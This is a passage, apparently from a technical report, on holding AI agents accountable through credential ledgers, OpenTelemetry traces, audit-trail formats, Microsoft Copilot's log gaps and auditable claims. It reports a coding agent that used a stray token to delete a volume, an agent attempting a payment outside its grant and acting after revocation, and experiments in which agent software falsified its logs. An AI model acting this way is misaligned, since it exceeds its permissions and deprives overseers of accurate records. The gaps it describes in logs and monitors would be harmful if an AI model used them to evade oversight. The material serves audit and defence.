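To find unused permissions, an investigator starts with the scopes in row 1 and crosses out those that appear in an allowed use. The investigator crosses out reading files (row 2) and sending email (row 6), which leaves changing claims. But row 6 came after the revocation, so claims-helper used only one of its three permissions, reading files, while the grant was valid.

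The company should look at several months of runs before deciding whether to remove the other two, because run 32 lasted about 20 minutes and another claim might need both. It also has to be sure that every service reports its entries. If the claims system sends nothing to the ledger, changing claims will look unused however often the agent does it.

Row 3 records an attempt by claims-helper to do something outside its grant. The payment service refused the request, so the row doesn't count as a use. The agent may have misunderstood the task, or a document in the file may have contained an attacker's instructions. The ledger can't show which happened, but an execution timeline might.

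To find actions after the revocation, the investigator lists every token that belongs to grant G-12 and looks for uses after 10:20:00. The only one is the email in row 6, logged 72 seconds after the revocation. Someone who searched for T-890, the token in the refused request, rather than the grant number would miss the email, because claims-helper had a new token by then. If the mail gateway's clock ran two minutes ahead of the authorization server's, however, the email went out before the revocation.

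The gateway could accept the email because it can check a signed token by itself. T-891 had a valid signature and hadn't expired. Without further precautions, the gateway would have accepted it until 10:29:30, nine and a half minutes after the revocation. The company could make the gateway check every token with the authorization server, which would add a request each time, or have the server notify services of revocations. Kasselman and colleagues require any service that receives such a notice to stop accepting the token without undue delay. The ledger doesn't show whether the gateway received one, so the company should record the delivery of these notices too.

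With a static key, an undelivered notice could leave the agent with access for months. Expiry limits how long that access lasts, but it does little against fast mistakes such as the deletion at PocketOS.

### Keeping secrets out of the ledger

A ledger of whole tokens would give working credentials to anyone who read it. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds an access token in a log file or crash dump and uses it for a new transaction, perhaps with a larger amount. The ledger should instead contain the token's serial number, such as T-891, which can't be used to gain access. If a token has no serial number, the company can log a hash of it. This is safe for long random strings, but not for short passwords, which an attacker can guess and hash until one matches.

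Even if it contained no secrets, the ledger would help an intruder plan an attack. It shows which agents have wide permissions, which permissions nobody uses and which services still accept tokens after they have been revoked. The location entry suggested for PocketOS would help an intruder more, because it gives the name of a file that contains a powerful token. That entry belongs in a separate list that few people can open.

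Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that when records cross company boundaries, their trace identifiers and delegation chains disclose roughly how large a workflow is, how it is structured and who took part, and that people already use such data for reconnaissance. They suggest replacing the chain at the boundary with a meaningless identifier and keeping the key to it at the company that started the task. Munoz recommends restricting access to exported records because long-lived identifiers make it easy to follow one agent across many requests.

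This protection makes investigators depend on the list that connects the meaningless identifiers to the insurance company's agents. If the company loses the list, its partners' logs no longer show it which agent acted. It therefore has to keep the list for as long as the logs exist, including the entries for retired agents. Sheffer asked in the review how long, and in which registry, an organisation should keep an agent's identifier after the agent is gone. Version 03, published a month later, covers issuing and renewing credentials but has no step for retiring an agent. It would be sensible never to reuse an identifier, because old log entries would otherwise appear to describe the new agent.

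### Shared accounts and services that accept only static keys

The draft's requirement of one identifier per agent would end shared accounts if every service supported it, but many don't. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Of those servers, 53% relied on static API keys and only 8.5% used OAuth. Many open-source servers are hobby projects, so commercial services may do better, but an organisation will probably have to deal with static keys for some time.

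Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to trade its main credential for a second one that an older system accepts. If the second credential is a static key, the agent would hold that key itself. It is safer for a separate program, called a broker, to hold the key, in line with Bu's advice to separate the model from the credentials. Claims-helper proves its identity to the broker with its own certificate, and the broker checks the request, adds the key and forwards it to the service. The service still records only the shared key, but the broker's log shows which agent made each request and for whom.

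A broker can also impose limits that a service such as Railway doesn't offer. If PocketOS had kept Crane's token in a broker that forwarded only requests about domains, the broker would have blocked the `volumeDelete` call.

That would have worked only if the broker had held the sole copy of the token. The coding agent found a copy in an old file and could have used it to call Railway directly. To detect such calls, the company has to compare the service's log with the broker's. A request that appears only in the service's log either was made with another copy of the key or went through the broker without being logged. The comparison can't identify the caller, but an unmatched request is reason enough to replace the key. The company also has to protect the broker well, because an intruder who takes it over can use every key it holds.

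## OpenTelemetry traces: putting an agent's actions in order

The credential ledger for run 32 shows that claims-helper tried to pay a claim without permission, but not why. To find out, an investigator needs an execution timeline that connects each of the agent's steps to its cause.

Many organisations already run software that can produce most of a timeline. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project with common formats and tools for recording what programs do, mainly to help developers find faults. Datadog (2026) reported that it graduated from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation in May 2026, a status the industry body reserves for mature projects. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents are much less mature.

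### Traces, spans and parents

OpenTelemetry records each operation as a span, which has an identifier, a name, a start time, an end time and a set of fields called attributes. A trace is the group of spans that belong to one task, all with the same trace ID. If one operation takes place within another, the inner span stores the identifier of the outer span, called its parent.

When one program calls another, it sends these identifiers along in a header called `traceparent`. *Observability in 2026*, an overview for developers, calls this context propagation. A header might look like this:

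```
traceparent: 00-7c1e5a90d3b24f68a1c07e9b52d4f316-2f8d61c4b07a93e5-01
```

The trace ID and the caller's span ID follow the version number. The final `01` means the caller is keeping its own record of this trace. The second program copies the trace ID into its spans and records the caller's span as their parent.

The OpenTelemetry conventions for AI standardize the names of operations and attributes so that different tools can read the same trace. An agent's run is an `invoke_agent` span, a call to the model is usually a `chat` span, and a tool call is an `execute_tool` span. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* set out how important each attribute is. The table lists the main attributes as of April 2026.

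| Level | Agent's run | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Operation, model provider | Operation |
| Required in some cases | Agent's ID, name and version; conversation ID; model; type of error | Type of error |
| Recommended | Token counts, model settings, why the model stopped | Tool's name, type and description; call ID |
| Only if the user opts in | Instructions, messages, tool definitions | Arguments, result |

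By default, a trace can show that `send_email` ran for two seconds, but not who received the email. OpenTelemetry leaves out prompts, arguments and results because they are often large and sensitive. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows how to include them in GitHub Copilot for VS Code, where one setting turns on tracing and a separate one adds this content. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting a reference on the span. The April text still listed a common format for those references as a to-do.

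The names also keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in five successive releases. For example, version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of a tool call's span name. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing recording software not to switch versions by default, so old and new names will both be in use. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) adds that the conventions moved to their own repository in June and had no official release by 21 August. A company that wants to search a year of traces should record which version each agent used, because a search for the new name will miss the older runs without warning.

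### One run in two orders

Suppose that at 11:00 M. Okafor asks claims-helper to send a customer an offer for car repairs under claim 4517. In run 33, the agent gets the claim file and a garage's repair estimate, then passes the offer to the second agent, letter-writer, which sends it. The table sorts the events by the time recorded in each log but numbers them in the order they happened, except for 3 and 4, which ran in parallel. It leaves out later model steps.

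| Logged time | No. | Event | Cause | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | 1 | Okafor's request arrives | None | Claims-helper |
| 11:00:02 | 2 | The model asks for two tool calls at once | 1 | Claims-helper |
| 11:00:03 | 4 | The garage's estimate arrives | 2 | Claims-helper |
| 11:00:07 | 3 | Claim file 4517 arrives | 2 | Claims-helper |
| 11:00:09 | 5 | Policy check refuses an email that includes the customer's bank details | 3 and 4 | Policy check |
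| 11:00:12 | 6 | Claims-helper retries without the bank details; policy check holds the email for approval | 5 | Policy check |
| 11:03:38 | 9 | The email goes out | 8 | Mail gateway |
| 11:03:40 | 7 | L. Brandt, a supervisor, approves the offer | 6 | Approval service |
| 11:03:41 | 8 | Claims-helper hands the offer to letter-writer | 7 | Claims-helper |

The same events form this tree of causes:

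```
1 Request
└─ 2 Model step
   ├─ 4 Repair estimate
   └─ 3 Claim file
      └─ 5 Email refused (also depends on 4)
         └─ 6 Retry, held for approval
            └─ 7 Approval
               └─ 8 Hand-off to letter-writer
                  └─ 9 Email sent
```

The tree correctly puts Brandt's approval before the company's offer email. The logged times show the email going out two seconds before the approval, which would break the company's rules, but the mail gateway's clock is six seconds slow. The email actually went out at 11:03:44.

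Events 3 and 4 cause a milder problem. The model requested both at once, and the garage happened to answer first. A list has to put one above the other, so a reader might conclude that the agent opened the claim file because of something in the estimate. The tree shows them as separate branches.

In a tree, a span can have only one parent, but the refused email depended on both the file and the estimate. OpenTelemetry also lets a span link to other spans, so a link can record the second cause.

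An ordinary OpenTelemetry trace of run 33 would be flatter than the tree above:

```
invoke_agent claims-helper
├─ chat
├─ execute_tool read_claim_file
├─ execute_tool get_estimate
├─ execute_tool send_email (error)
├─ execute_tool send_email
└─ invoke_agent letter-writer
   └─ execute_tool send_email
```

A tool call's parent span shows which run the call belongs to, but not which model step requested it. The call ID can link the call to that step, because the model's request contains the same ID. However, the request is part of the model's messages, which OpenTelemetry records only if the user opts in.

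Brandt's approval is missing because the conventions have no operation or attribute for approvals. TinyFish argues that the conventions are designed for people debugging software. They identify the agent and its version, but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. That criticism is fair from an investigator's point of view, though a company can add its own span for approvals. The span should contain a hash of the text Brandt approved, so an investigator can check whether letter-writer sent the same text.

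### Clocks, retries and lost identifiers

An investigator can sometimes measure how wrong a clock is. Suppose letter-writer's span for the final tool call starts at 11:03:43 and ends at 11:03:45. The gateway must have sent the email between those times, but its log entry is stamped 11:03:38, so its clock is five to seven seconds behind letter-writer's. If letter-writer's clock agrees with the approval service's, the email went out after the approval. This calculation works only if the investigator can tell that the span and the gateway's log entry are about the same email.

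Retries make it hard to count actions. Run 33 has three `send_email` spans, but only one email reached the customer. Each attempt has its own span ID, and the standard attributes for tool calls include no field linking a retry to the earlier attempt. They also have no standard value for a refusal, so it may look like a network failure. Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing traces, recommends passing a failed tool call's error status up to the parent span. That makes refusals easier to find, but run 33 would then show an error even though the email eventually went out.

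The opposite mistake, marking a span as failed when the action succeeded, is more serious. For example, a mail gateway may deliver an email but lose its connection before confirming the delivery. The agent records a failure and tries again, so the customer gets two emails. The usual remedy is to give both attempts the same request number, so the gateway can recognise the second one and ignore it.

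Identifiers often disappear when a request enters another company's system. Claims-helper sends its `traceparent` header to the garage, but the garage may ignore it, because a careless or hostile caller could put any value in that header and mix its own requests into the garage's traces. If the garage starts a new trace, its log will be complete but nothing will connect it to run 33. OpsPilot's *Observability Gap Detection with OpenTelemetry* describes the same fault inside a single company, where a service looks healthy on its own but is disconnected from the rest of the trace. Claims-helper should record the reference number from the garage's reply so that both companies can search for it.

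### Counters instead of clocks

In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way to order events with logical counters instead of clocks. Each program keeps a counter, raises it by one for every event and sends its value with every message. A program that receives a message sets its own counter to one more than the larger of its current value and the value it received.

In run 33, the approval service might record Brandt's approval as event 12 and send that number with its answer. Claims-helper's counter is at 10 when the answer arrives, so it jumps to 13, one more than the approval's number. Claims-helper then records the hand-off as 14. Letter-writer receives the task at 15 and calls the mail gateway at 16, and the gateway records the email as 17. The approval has a lower number than the email even if the gateway's clock is slow.

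A cause always has a lower number than its effect, but two events can also have different numbers when neither led to the other, as the estimate and the claim file would. Programs can tell these cases apart if each one keeps a separate counter for every participant (a vector clock), but this requires sending more data.

Counters solve only part of the problem. The garage can ignore a counter just as it ignores a trace ID, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents don't include a counter, so the company would have to add its own attribute. An investigator also needs the actual time to answer some questions, such as how long an agent kept working after the security team revoked its grant.

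### Where to record

| Recording point | Sees | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Prompts, model steps, tool calls, work on local files | Tools that the model's provider runs; what a service did with a request; anything after the agent or its user turns recording off |
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | Every request that passes through it, including those it refuses | Requests that take another route; local work; the steps behind a request |
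| Receiving service | What happened to the data, whoever the caller was | Requests that never arrived; the agent and the task, if callers share a key and send no trace ID |

The PocketOS deletion shows why it matters where an agent's actions are recorded. A recorder inside the coding agent could have captured its steps from opening the file with the token to sending the deletion request. A gateway for the agent's approved tools would probably have recorded nothing, since the agent sent its request straight to Railway. Railway recorded the deletion but could not easily tell that an agent had requested it.

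Recording inside the process also depends on the product. According to OpenTelemetry's walkthrough, Copilot in VS Code exports traces, OpenAI's Codex exports log events and measurements, and Anthropic's Claude Code has traces only in beta. A company that uses all three can't expect the same tree from each. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0 of a tool that observes running Linux programs without changes to their source code. It could help with an agent that exports nothing, but observing a request from outside the program won't reveal which model step led to it.

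A company should record actions that are hard to undo both inside the agent, to capture what caused them, and at the service, to capture their effects. Both records need a shared identifier. Comparing them can expose missing entries.

### Sampling

Busy systems produce so many spans that companies often keep only a sample. Suppose the insurance company keeps 10% of its traces at random. If an intruder misuses claims-helper in 20 runs, the chance that the company keeps at least one of those traces is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. That's good enough to notice a pattern. But if a customer complains about one email, the chance of having its trace is only 10%.

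Fewer complete traces survive if each service picks its own sample. If three services each keep 10% independently, one run in a thousand leaves a complete trace. Later services can avoid this by following the first service's choice, which `traceparent` carries in its last two digits.

A company can also wait until a run ends and then decide whether to keep its trace. For agents, it would be better to keep the trace of every run that deletes something, pays someone, sends a message or changes a permission. Keeping only traces that contain an error or took unusually long could discard the record of a run like the deletion at PocketOS, which succeeded in nine seconds.

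While it waits, the software has to hold unfinished traces in memory. *OpenTelemetry Collector*, a blog post about the program that gathers and forwards spans, describes a Collector that silently dropped spans when it ran short of memory during an incident. An OpenTelemetry post from November warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting.

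Sampling makes sense for debugging, because one failed run often resembles another. For accountability, a company should keep at least a short record of every tool call that changes something. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format, estimates that an agent with 10,000 records a day would need 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. The total is small largely because the format leaves out prompts, arguments and results, which a company could sample separately. OpenTelemetry allows this, since its optional function for uploading content should run even when the software discards the span. But the company then has to make sure it doesn't store a prompt without a record of what the agent did next.

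### Keeping the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is better evidence than an explanation requested afterwards, because neither the outcome nor an investigator's question could have influenced it. If PocketOS's agent had written "this volume belongs to staging" before it deleted the volume, Crane would have had some support for the agent's later claim that it had guessed wrong. Reasoning can also help an investigator find the document that misled an agent, for instance if the model repeats an instruction from it.

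The model's written reasoning may not describe what produced the action, for the same reasons that confessions are unreliable, and investigators may trust it too much because it is fluent. It can also contain customers' data or a password that the model came across. Storing it takes up space, and some providers return only a summary.

As a compromise, Sharif's format allows a hash of the reasoning in the audit record but prohibits the text. This protects privacy, but investigators can't read the reasoning unless the company also keeps the text somewhere else. For runs that include an action the company can't undo, it would be reasonable to keep the text for about a month in storage that few people can open. An investigator should use it as a lead and check it against the tool calls and their results.

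### The Agent Audit Trail

Sharif, of the company CyberSecAI, designed the Agent Audit Trail for auditors and submitted it to the IETF as an individual proposal. Version 01, from 19 August 2026, requires twelve fields in every record. These include the agent's ID and version, the type of action, its outcome and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. A hash in each record makes later changes detectable.

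| | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | Agent Audit Trail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's ID and version | If available | Always |
| Refusals | An error like any other | Outcome "denied", with optional reason codes |
| Arguments of a tool call | In full, if the user opts in | Hash only |
| Meaning of "parent" | The operation that contains this one | The previous record |
| Parallel work | Several spans under one parent | A separate session for each path |
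| User and individual token | No field | No field |

The label for when the software wrote a record matters because ordinary logs can leave the order of events unclear. If the software first records a policy check after an email has gone out, the log can't prove that the check came first. Sharif therefore requires software to record a decision to refuse or escalate an action before any action takes place. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif also requires a record before every payment, message or database change.

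The label is only as reliable as the software that writes it. In Sharif's example of a £500 payment, the record of a sanctions check is labelled "pre_execution", yet it includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which no software could have known until the check finished. This is probably a slip in the example, but a real log could contain the same contradiction. An optional timestamp from an outside authority would be stronger evidence. Sharif also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the records for agents with stronger forms of identity.

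The format shows causes less well than a trace does. If claims-helper logged run 33 as a single session, the claim file's parent would be the repair estimate, only because the estimate arrived just before it. Other fields record a few causes, such as which call a tool's response belongs to. Parallel paths must go into separate sessions, but the draft leaves unclear whether two simultaneous tool calls count. The draft also requires the record of a hand-off to refer to the new session but defines no field for that reference, so two companies may put it in different places.

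The format's checks can also miss clock errors. Times must never run backwards within a session, but letter-writer would keep its own trail, so the email at 11:03:38 and the approval at 11:03:40 would be in different sessions and a validator would accept both. Approvals also fit the format awkwardly, because it has a record for asking a person and a field for a person's intervention, but no record type for a plain "yes" like Brandt's.

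The insurance company could use both formats. It could sample the traces of harmless runs and write an audit record for every refusal, approval, hand-off and outgoing email. It could put the trace ID in the part of the record that allows extra fields, and should add Okafor's name and the token's serial number there to connect each record to the credential ledger.

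## Missing entries in Microsoft 365 Copilot's log, and how to test a claim that everything is recorded

Until August 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, sometimes used a company file in an answer without naming it in the company's audit log. Copilot could open only files that the user already had permission to read, so the flaw gave nobody new access. But an employee who planned to join a competitor could have used Copilot to go through files, and an investigator who later searched the log for those files would have found nothing.

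Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security training company Pistachio, noticed the gap on 4 July 2025. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he was testing a new feature that relied on the log, not looking for flaws. He concludes that entries could go missing by accident, so any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August may have an incomplete log. Michael Bargury of Zenity had already described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, as heise online's *AI assistant* reports.

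Korman told Microsoft about the gap immediately, and Microsoft announced a full fix for 17 August. *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a test a few days later in which the log listed the files Copilot had used.

On 14 August, Microsoft told Korman it did not plan to inform customers. It also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw. In the reply Korman quotes, Microsoft said customers didn't need to do anything because the fix would reach Copilot automatically. It later said it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". Korman concedes that this matches Microsoft's policy for cloud services but disagrees with the policy.

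Korman seems to be right about this flaw. An update fixes the software but does not correct old log entries. If a company had investigated a leak in the spring of 2025 and cleared an employee because the log showed no access, learning of the flaw would have given it a reason to reopen the case.

The accounts differ on what was missing. Pistachio describes an empty log, while Office 365 for IT Pros describes an entry without the file's name. From such an entry, an investigator could at least see when the employee had used Copilot. A search for the file's name would fail in both cases.

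### Testing a log by doing things

Microsoft says in its documentation that its audit system automatically logs Copilot activity for any organisation that has auditing turned on. A customer can test a claim like this by doing something that should create a log entry and then looking for it.

*Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) describes such a test of Microsoft's tool for building agents. In August 2025, researchers at Datadog created an agent, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours for the log to catch up, then compared it with Microsoft's list of logged events and found that four types of event were missing. An attacker with editing rights could have removed an agent's login requirement, turned off the recording of its conversations, published the new version and extracted data through it, without leaving log entries for those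 changes.

Microsoft fixed the logging of the four events by October, and Datadog confirmed the fix. In November, two of them were missing again. They later appeared only some of the time, and in March 2026 Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog had also reported a fifth event, but Microsoft replied that its logging worked as intended and changed the documentation to match.

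An intermittent fault like this is hard to catch with a single test. If a log drops one event in ten at random, one test will miss the fault nine times out of ten. A company would need 29 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one drop (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). It should also repeat the tests after updates, since an update may break logging that worked before.

Tests of this kind also depend on which requests the tester thinks to try. Copilot normally logged the files it used, so a tester who tried only ordinary requests could have missed the gap Korman found.

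### Five requirements for an audit

The missing file name is one example of a wider problem, which is that a log can have plenty of entries and still not answer an auditor's question. Nian and colleagues list five things an auditor needs to establish and name a property of the record for each:

| Property | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The entry shows that Copilot answered a question but omits the file it read |
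| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Did the action follow the rules? | The rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that made the call but not the agent that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a trace |

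Each property can fail while the other four hold. Nian and colleagues also propose measures for them. For action recoverability, one measure is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Another is the share of necessary fields that an entry contains, averaged over all entries.

These averages can hide a serious gap. Suppose Copilot reads 200 files and the log has an entry for each. Every entry should contain a user, a time, an action and a file name, but ten entries lack the file name. The log then scores 100% on the first measure and 98.75% on the second. If those ten files are the ones a departing employee was interested in, the log is nearly useless for investigating that employee.

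The paper's main formal result is that a rule is undecidable from a log if a field the rule requires is missing from every relevant entry. An auditor needs all the required fields to decide the rule, and combining the entries still leaves one missing. For example, if a log has no approval field, an auditor can't use it to decide the rule "an agent may send an email only after a person has approved it", or any other rule about approvals, however many emails are logged in the same format.

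The result depends on what "required" means. If a rule says that a person must approve every email and that the agent must send it before 18:00, an auditor can tell that an email sent at 19:00 broke the rule even if the log has no approval field. The proposition is correct only if a "required" field is one that an auditor needs both to conclude that the rule was followed and to conclude that it was broken.

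Copilot's log omitted the file name only sometimes, so its flaw was less regular than the case in the proposition. An auditor could still have found a violation in the complete entries. But nobody could have used the log to show that no employee had read a confidential file through Copilot, because any incomplete entry might have concerned that file.

### Evidence from code, running agents and lost logs

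Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of results. In the first, a program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, for known patterns of insecure programming. It reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the language model without checking it.

These numbers are weak evidence about records, because a tool's security doesn't determine how much it logs. Nian and colleagues argue that security is a prerequisite for trustworthy records and present the scan only as indirect evidence. The count may also include many false alarms. When they ran a later version of the program on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, automatic sorting classified 615 of the 680 findings as probably false.

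The second set of results is more useful to a company deciding whether to record actions before they happen. A program called Aegis intercepted each tool call, searched its arguments for signs of danger, applied the company's rules and wrote a signed record. It then allowed the call, blocked it or held it for a person to review. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model usually takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks the researchers prepared.

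It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a company whose agents make 10,000 harmless calls a day would get about 120 false alarms daily, which would probably be a bigger problem for it than the delay.

The third set concerns logs that no longer exist. The researchers made each agent favour certain words in a secret statistical pattern. Anyone with the key to the pattern could work out from the final text which agent had written which part. With four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. In a harder test that stripped out all agent identifiers, it identified the right agent 22% to 24% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods.

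This kind of recovery works only if a company has built the pattern in beforehand. The pattern shows who wrote a passage but not which files the agent read or whether anyone approved its actions, so it would not have filled the gaps in Copilot's log.

All three tools come from Nian and colleagues' own group, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not fully audited any system.

### An intact log can be incomplete

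Two experiments from 2026 showed that a signed record can still be missing entries, although Nian and colleagues give signed records their highest grade for integrity.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests Oathpost, a service that decides whether an agent's tool call may run. Oathpost saves each decision in a hash chain before it answers the agent. If it can't save the decision, it refuses to answer, and an agent with strict settings then can't make the call. Shaw sent it 155,946 requests and caused 13 kinds of fault, such as database crashes and full storage. A separate program then compared the answers callers had received with the chain, and every decision that had reached a caller was there.

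Shaw then changed one database setting so that the database confirmed entries shortly before writing them to disk, and crashed it in five runs. Seven decisions disappeared after callers had received them, with at least one loss in every run. All five hash chains still passed verification because the lost entries were the newest, so each chain was shorter but every remaining link was correct.

Saving first limits how fast the service can run. On Shaw's laptop, it could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second for one customer before delays grew too long. The company's agents also stop working when the log does. That seems acceptable for payments and deletions, but perhaps not for an agent that looks up opening hours.

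It also creates entries for actions that may never have happened. In Shaw's fault tests, 287 recorded decisions never reached the caller, and another 4,548 arrived after the agent's software would have stopped waiting. A strict agent would not have made those calls, so an auditor who counts "allowed" entries as completed actions will count too many.

In the second experiment, the software that runs the agent falsified its own log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified the coding agent aider to omit one of the model's replies from the log in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified on all 28 false records because the software computed the hashes after making these changes.

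They also found gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model asked for several at once, it rejected the model's reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar fault affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet the resulting logs looked orderly.

Careful reading misses many alterations to a record. When Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records, one language model detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched records. Human readers, voting in groups of three, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

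### What makes a claim auditable

If neither signatures nor careful readers can establish that a log is complete, a company needs some other way to support a statement such as "we log everything our agent does". Zhao argues that the company should begin by making the statement precise. A claim about an agent is auditable if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy and its version
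- the actions and period it covers
- the records an auditor needs, who writes them and that the auditor can get them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails at the first item. Zhao's worked example, "a person approves every external email", also doesn't specify a policy, period or record, though it sounds more concrete.

The invented firm mentioned earlier, whose agent emails documents, has a policy, P-7, that covers emails with attachments to outside addresses. Each such email must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. The auditable version of the claim is that every such email the agent sent in March 2026 complied with version 3 of P-7. To check it, the auditor needs the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway.

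This version is narrower than the original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. If the firm passes the audit, it should publish the narrower claim, because the audit doesn't support the broader one.

The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one email broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records include every email and that every email complied. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

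### Five states of the evidence

Zhao applies these verdicts to five situations, labelled A to E:

| State | What the auditor has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings, which include an approval step and let it email any domain | Claim undecidable |
| B | Email tx-19: all three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | This email complied |
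| C | Email tx-23: a confirmation in the agent's chat window and a delivery, but no grant in a complete grant log | This email broke the policy; claim contradicted |
| D | Email tx-31: the agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | This email undecidable |
| E | A signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four from the agent's account | Fourth email undecidable |

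In state A, the settings show what the agent could do but not what it sent. An approval step in the settings doesn't prove that anyone used it. In state B, three systems separately recorded matching details, which is good evidence for one email. The auditor would still have to check every other delivery in March before supporting the claim.

State C depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. Someone using the account `user:alvarez` apparently clicked "yes" in the agent's chat window. The agent's own software wrote the record, so a software fault could have produced it without a click. The record also contains only the account and the time, so it doesn't show that Alvarez approved this recipient and this file.

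With a grant, Alvarez signs in to the authorization server, which records the approved recipient and attachment in a log that the agent can't change. The gateway can also check the grant before it delivers the email, so it can stop a mistaken email if the grant is missing, whereas an auditor may find a bad confirmation only weeks later. Even with the verdict in state C, Alvarez may have wanted the agent to send the email.

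In state D, no surviving record contains a grant for tx-31, just as none did for tx-23. But here the server's log for that hour disappeared during a storage migration. A grant may have existed, so an auditor who reported a violation could be wrong. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure of record-keeping.

In state E, the agent's log passes verification but has one email fewer than the gateway's. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it didn't log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could rule out some of these explanations.

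### Why one exception is enough

Suppose the agent sent 400 emails with attachments in March and 399 had valid grants. An auditor can refute the claim that all of them had grants with just the one email that lacked a valid grant and a complete grant log. Supporting the claim would require knowing that the agent sent no other emails with attachments that month.

An auditor who checks a random sample of 50 of the 400 entries would miss the single bad email 87.5% of the time. Zhao does not discuss sampling, but there is little reason to sample here because software can compare all 400 entries in moments.

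Zhao proves that support is impossible without certain evidence by comparing two possible histories that leave identical records. If the claim is true in one history and false in the other, no sound method can decide between them, because it sees the same evidence in both. The three conditions follow from this idea:

- **Coverage.** Start with a history in which every email complied. Add one unapproved email that the agent leaves out of its log and that no independent record captures. The records are unchanged, but the claim is now false. The auditor therefore needs evidence that rules out such an email, for example a log from a gateway that every email must pass.
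- **Authorization.** Keep the same emails, but suppose that nobody approved one of them and the agent recorded a confirmation anyway. If the agent's log is the only record of approvals, nothing in the evidence changes. The auditor therefore needs an independent record that a person approved the recipient and attachment.
- **Completeness as well as integrity.** Suppose the agent signs its log and deposits a hash of it with an outside party. An email that never entered the log changes neither the signature nor the hash, so the coverage argument still applies.

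The proofs are sound, but their assumptions are strong. Zhao assumes that an agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them, yet the aider experiment shows that software can invent entries. Zhao also assumes that independent systems accurately record everything that passes through them. Microsoft's audit log of the files a company's employees read with Copilot was incomplete, even though neither the employees nor the company controlled it. However, the log was not independent of Copilot, because Microsoft ran both. An auditor should send known emails and request known grants to test the gateway's log and the grant log, as Knowles tested Copilot Studio's.

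Worse records could also lead to a better verdict. In state E, the gateway's log can't establish that the agent sent an email, because people may use the same account. In state C, the agent's own entry for tx-23 shows that the agent sent it. Without that entry, the auditor couldn't have been sure of this, and the claim would have been undecidable instead of contradicted. A customer choosing a supplier should therefore not treat "undecidable" as a pass, especially if the supplier was responsible for the missing record.

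Zhao invented the example for teaching and has not tested the method on a real agent. Dai and colleagues tested the method's central step, the comparison with an independent record.

### Comparing two records in both directions

An auditor first looks in the agent's log for each delivery in the gateway's log. A delivery without a match may be an action that the agent failed to record. The auditor then looks in the gateway's log for each email in the agent's log. An entry without a match may be invented, or may record an email that failed in transit. If the logs share no identifier, the auditor has to match entries by recipient, attachment hash and approximate time.

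Dai and colleagues kept a second record of everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, and of the programs the software started and the files it changed. The agent's software could not write to this record. In one test, they set the rules for comparing the two records before any of the agents ran, then altered 66 of the agents' own records by removing, changing or adding one item in each. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records, though it found real omissions by SWE-agent in 15 of them.

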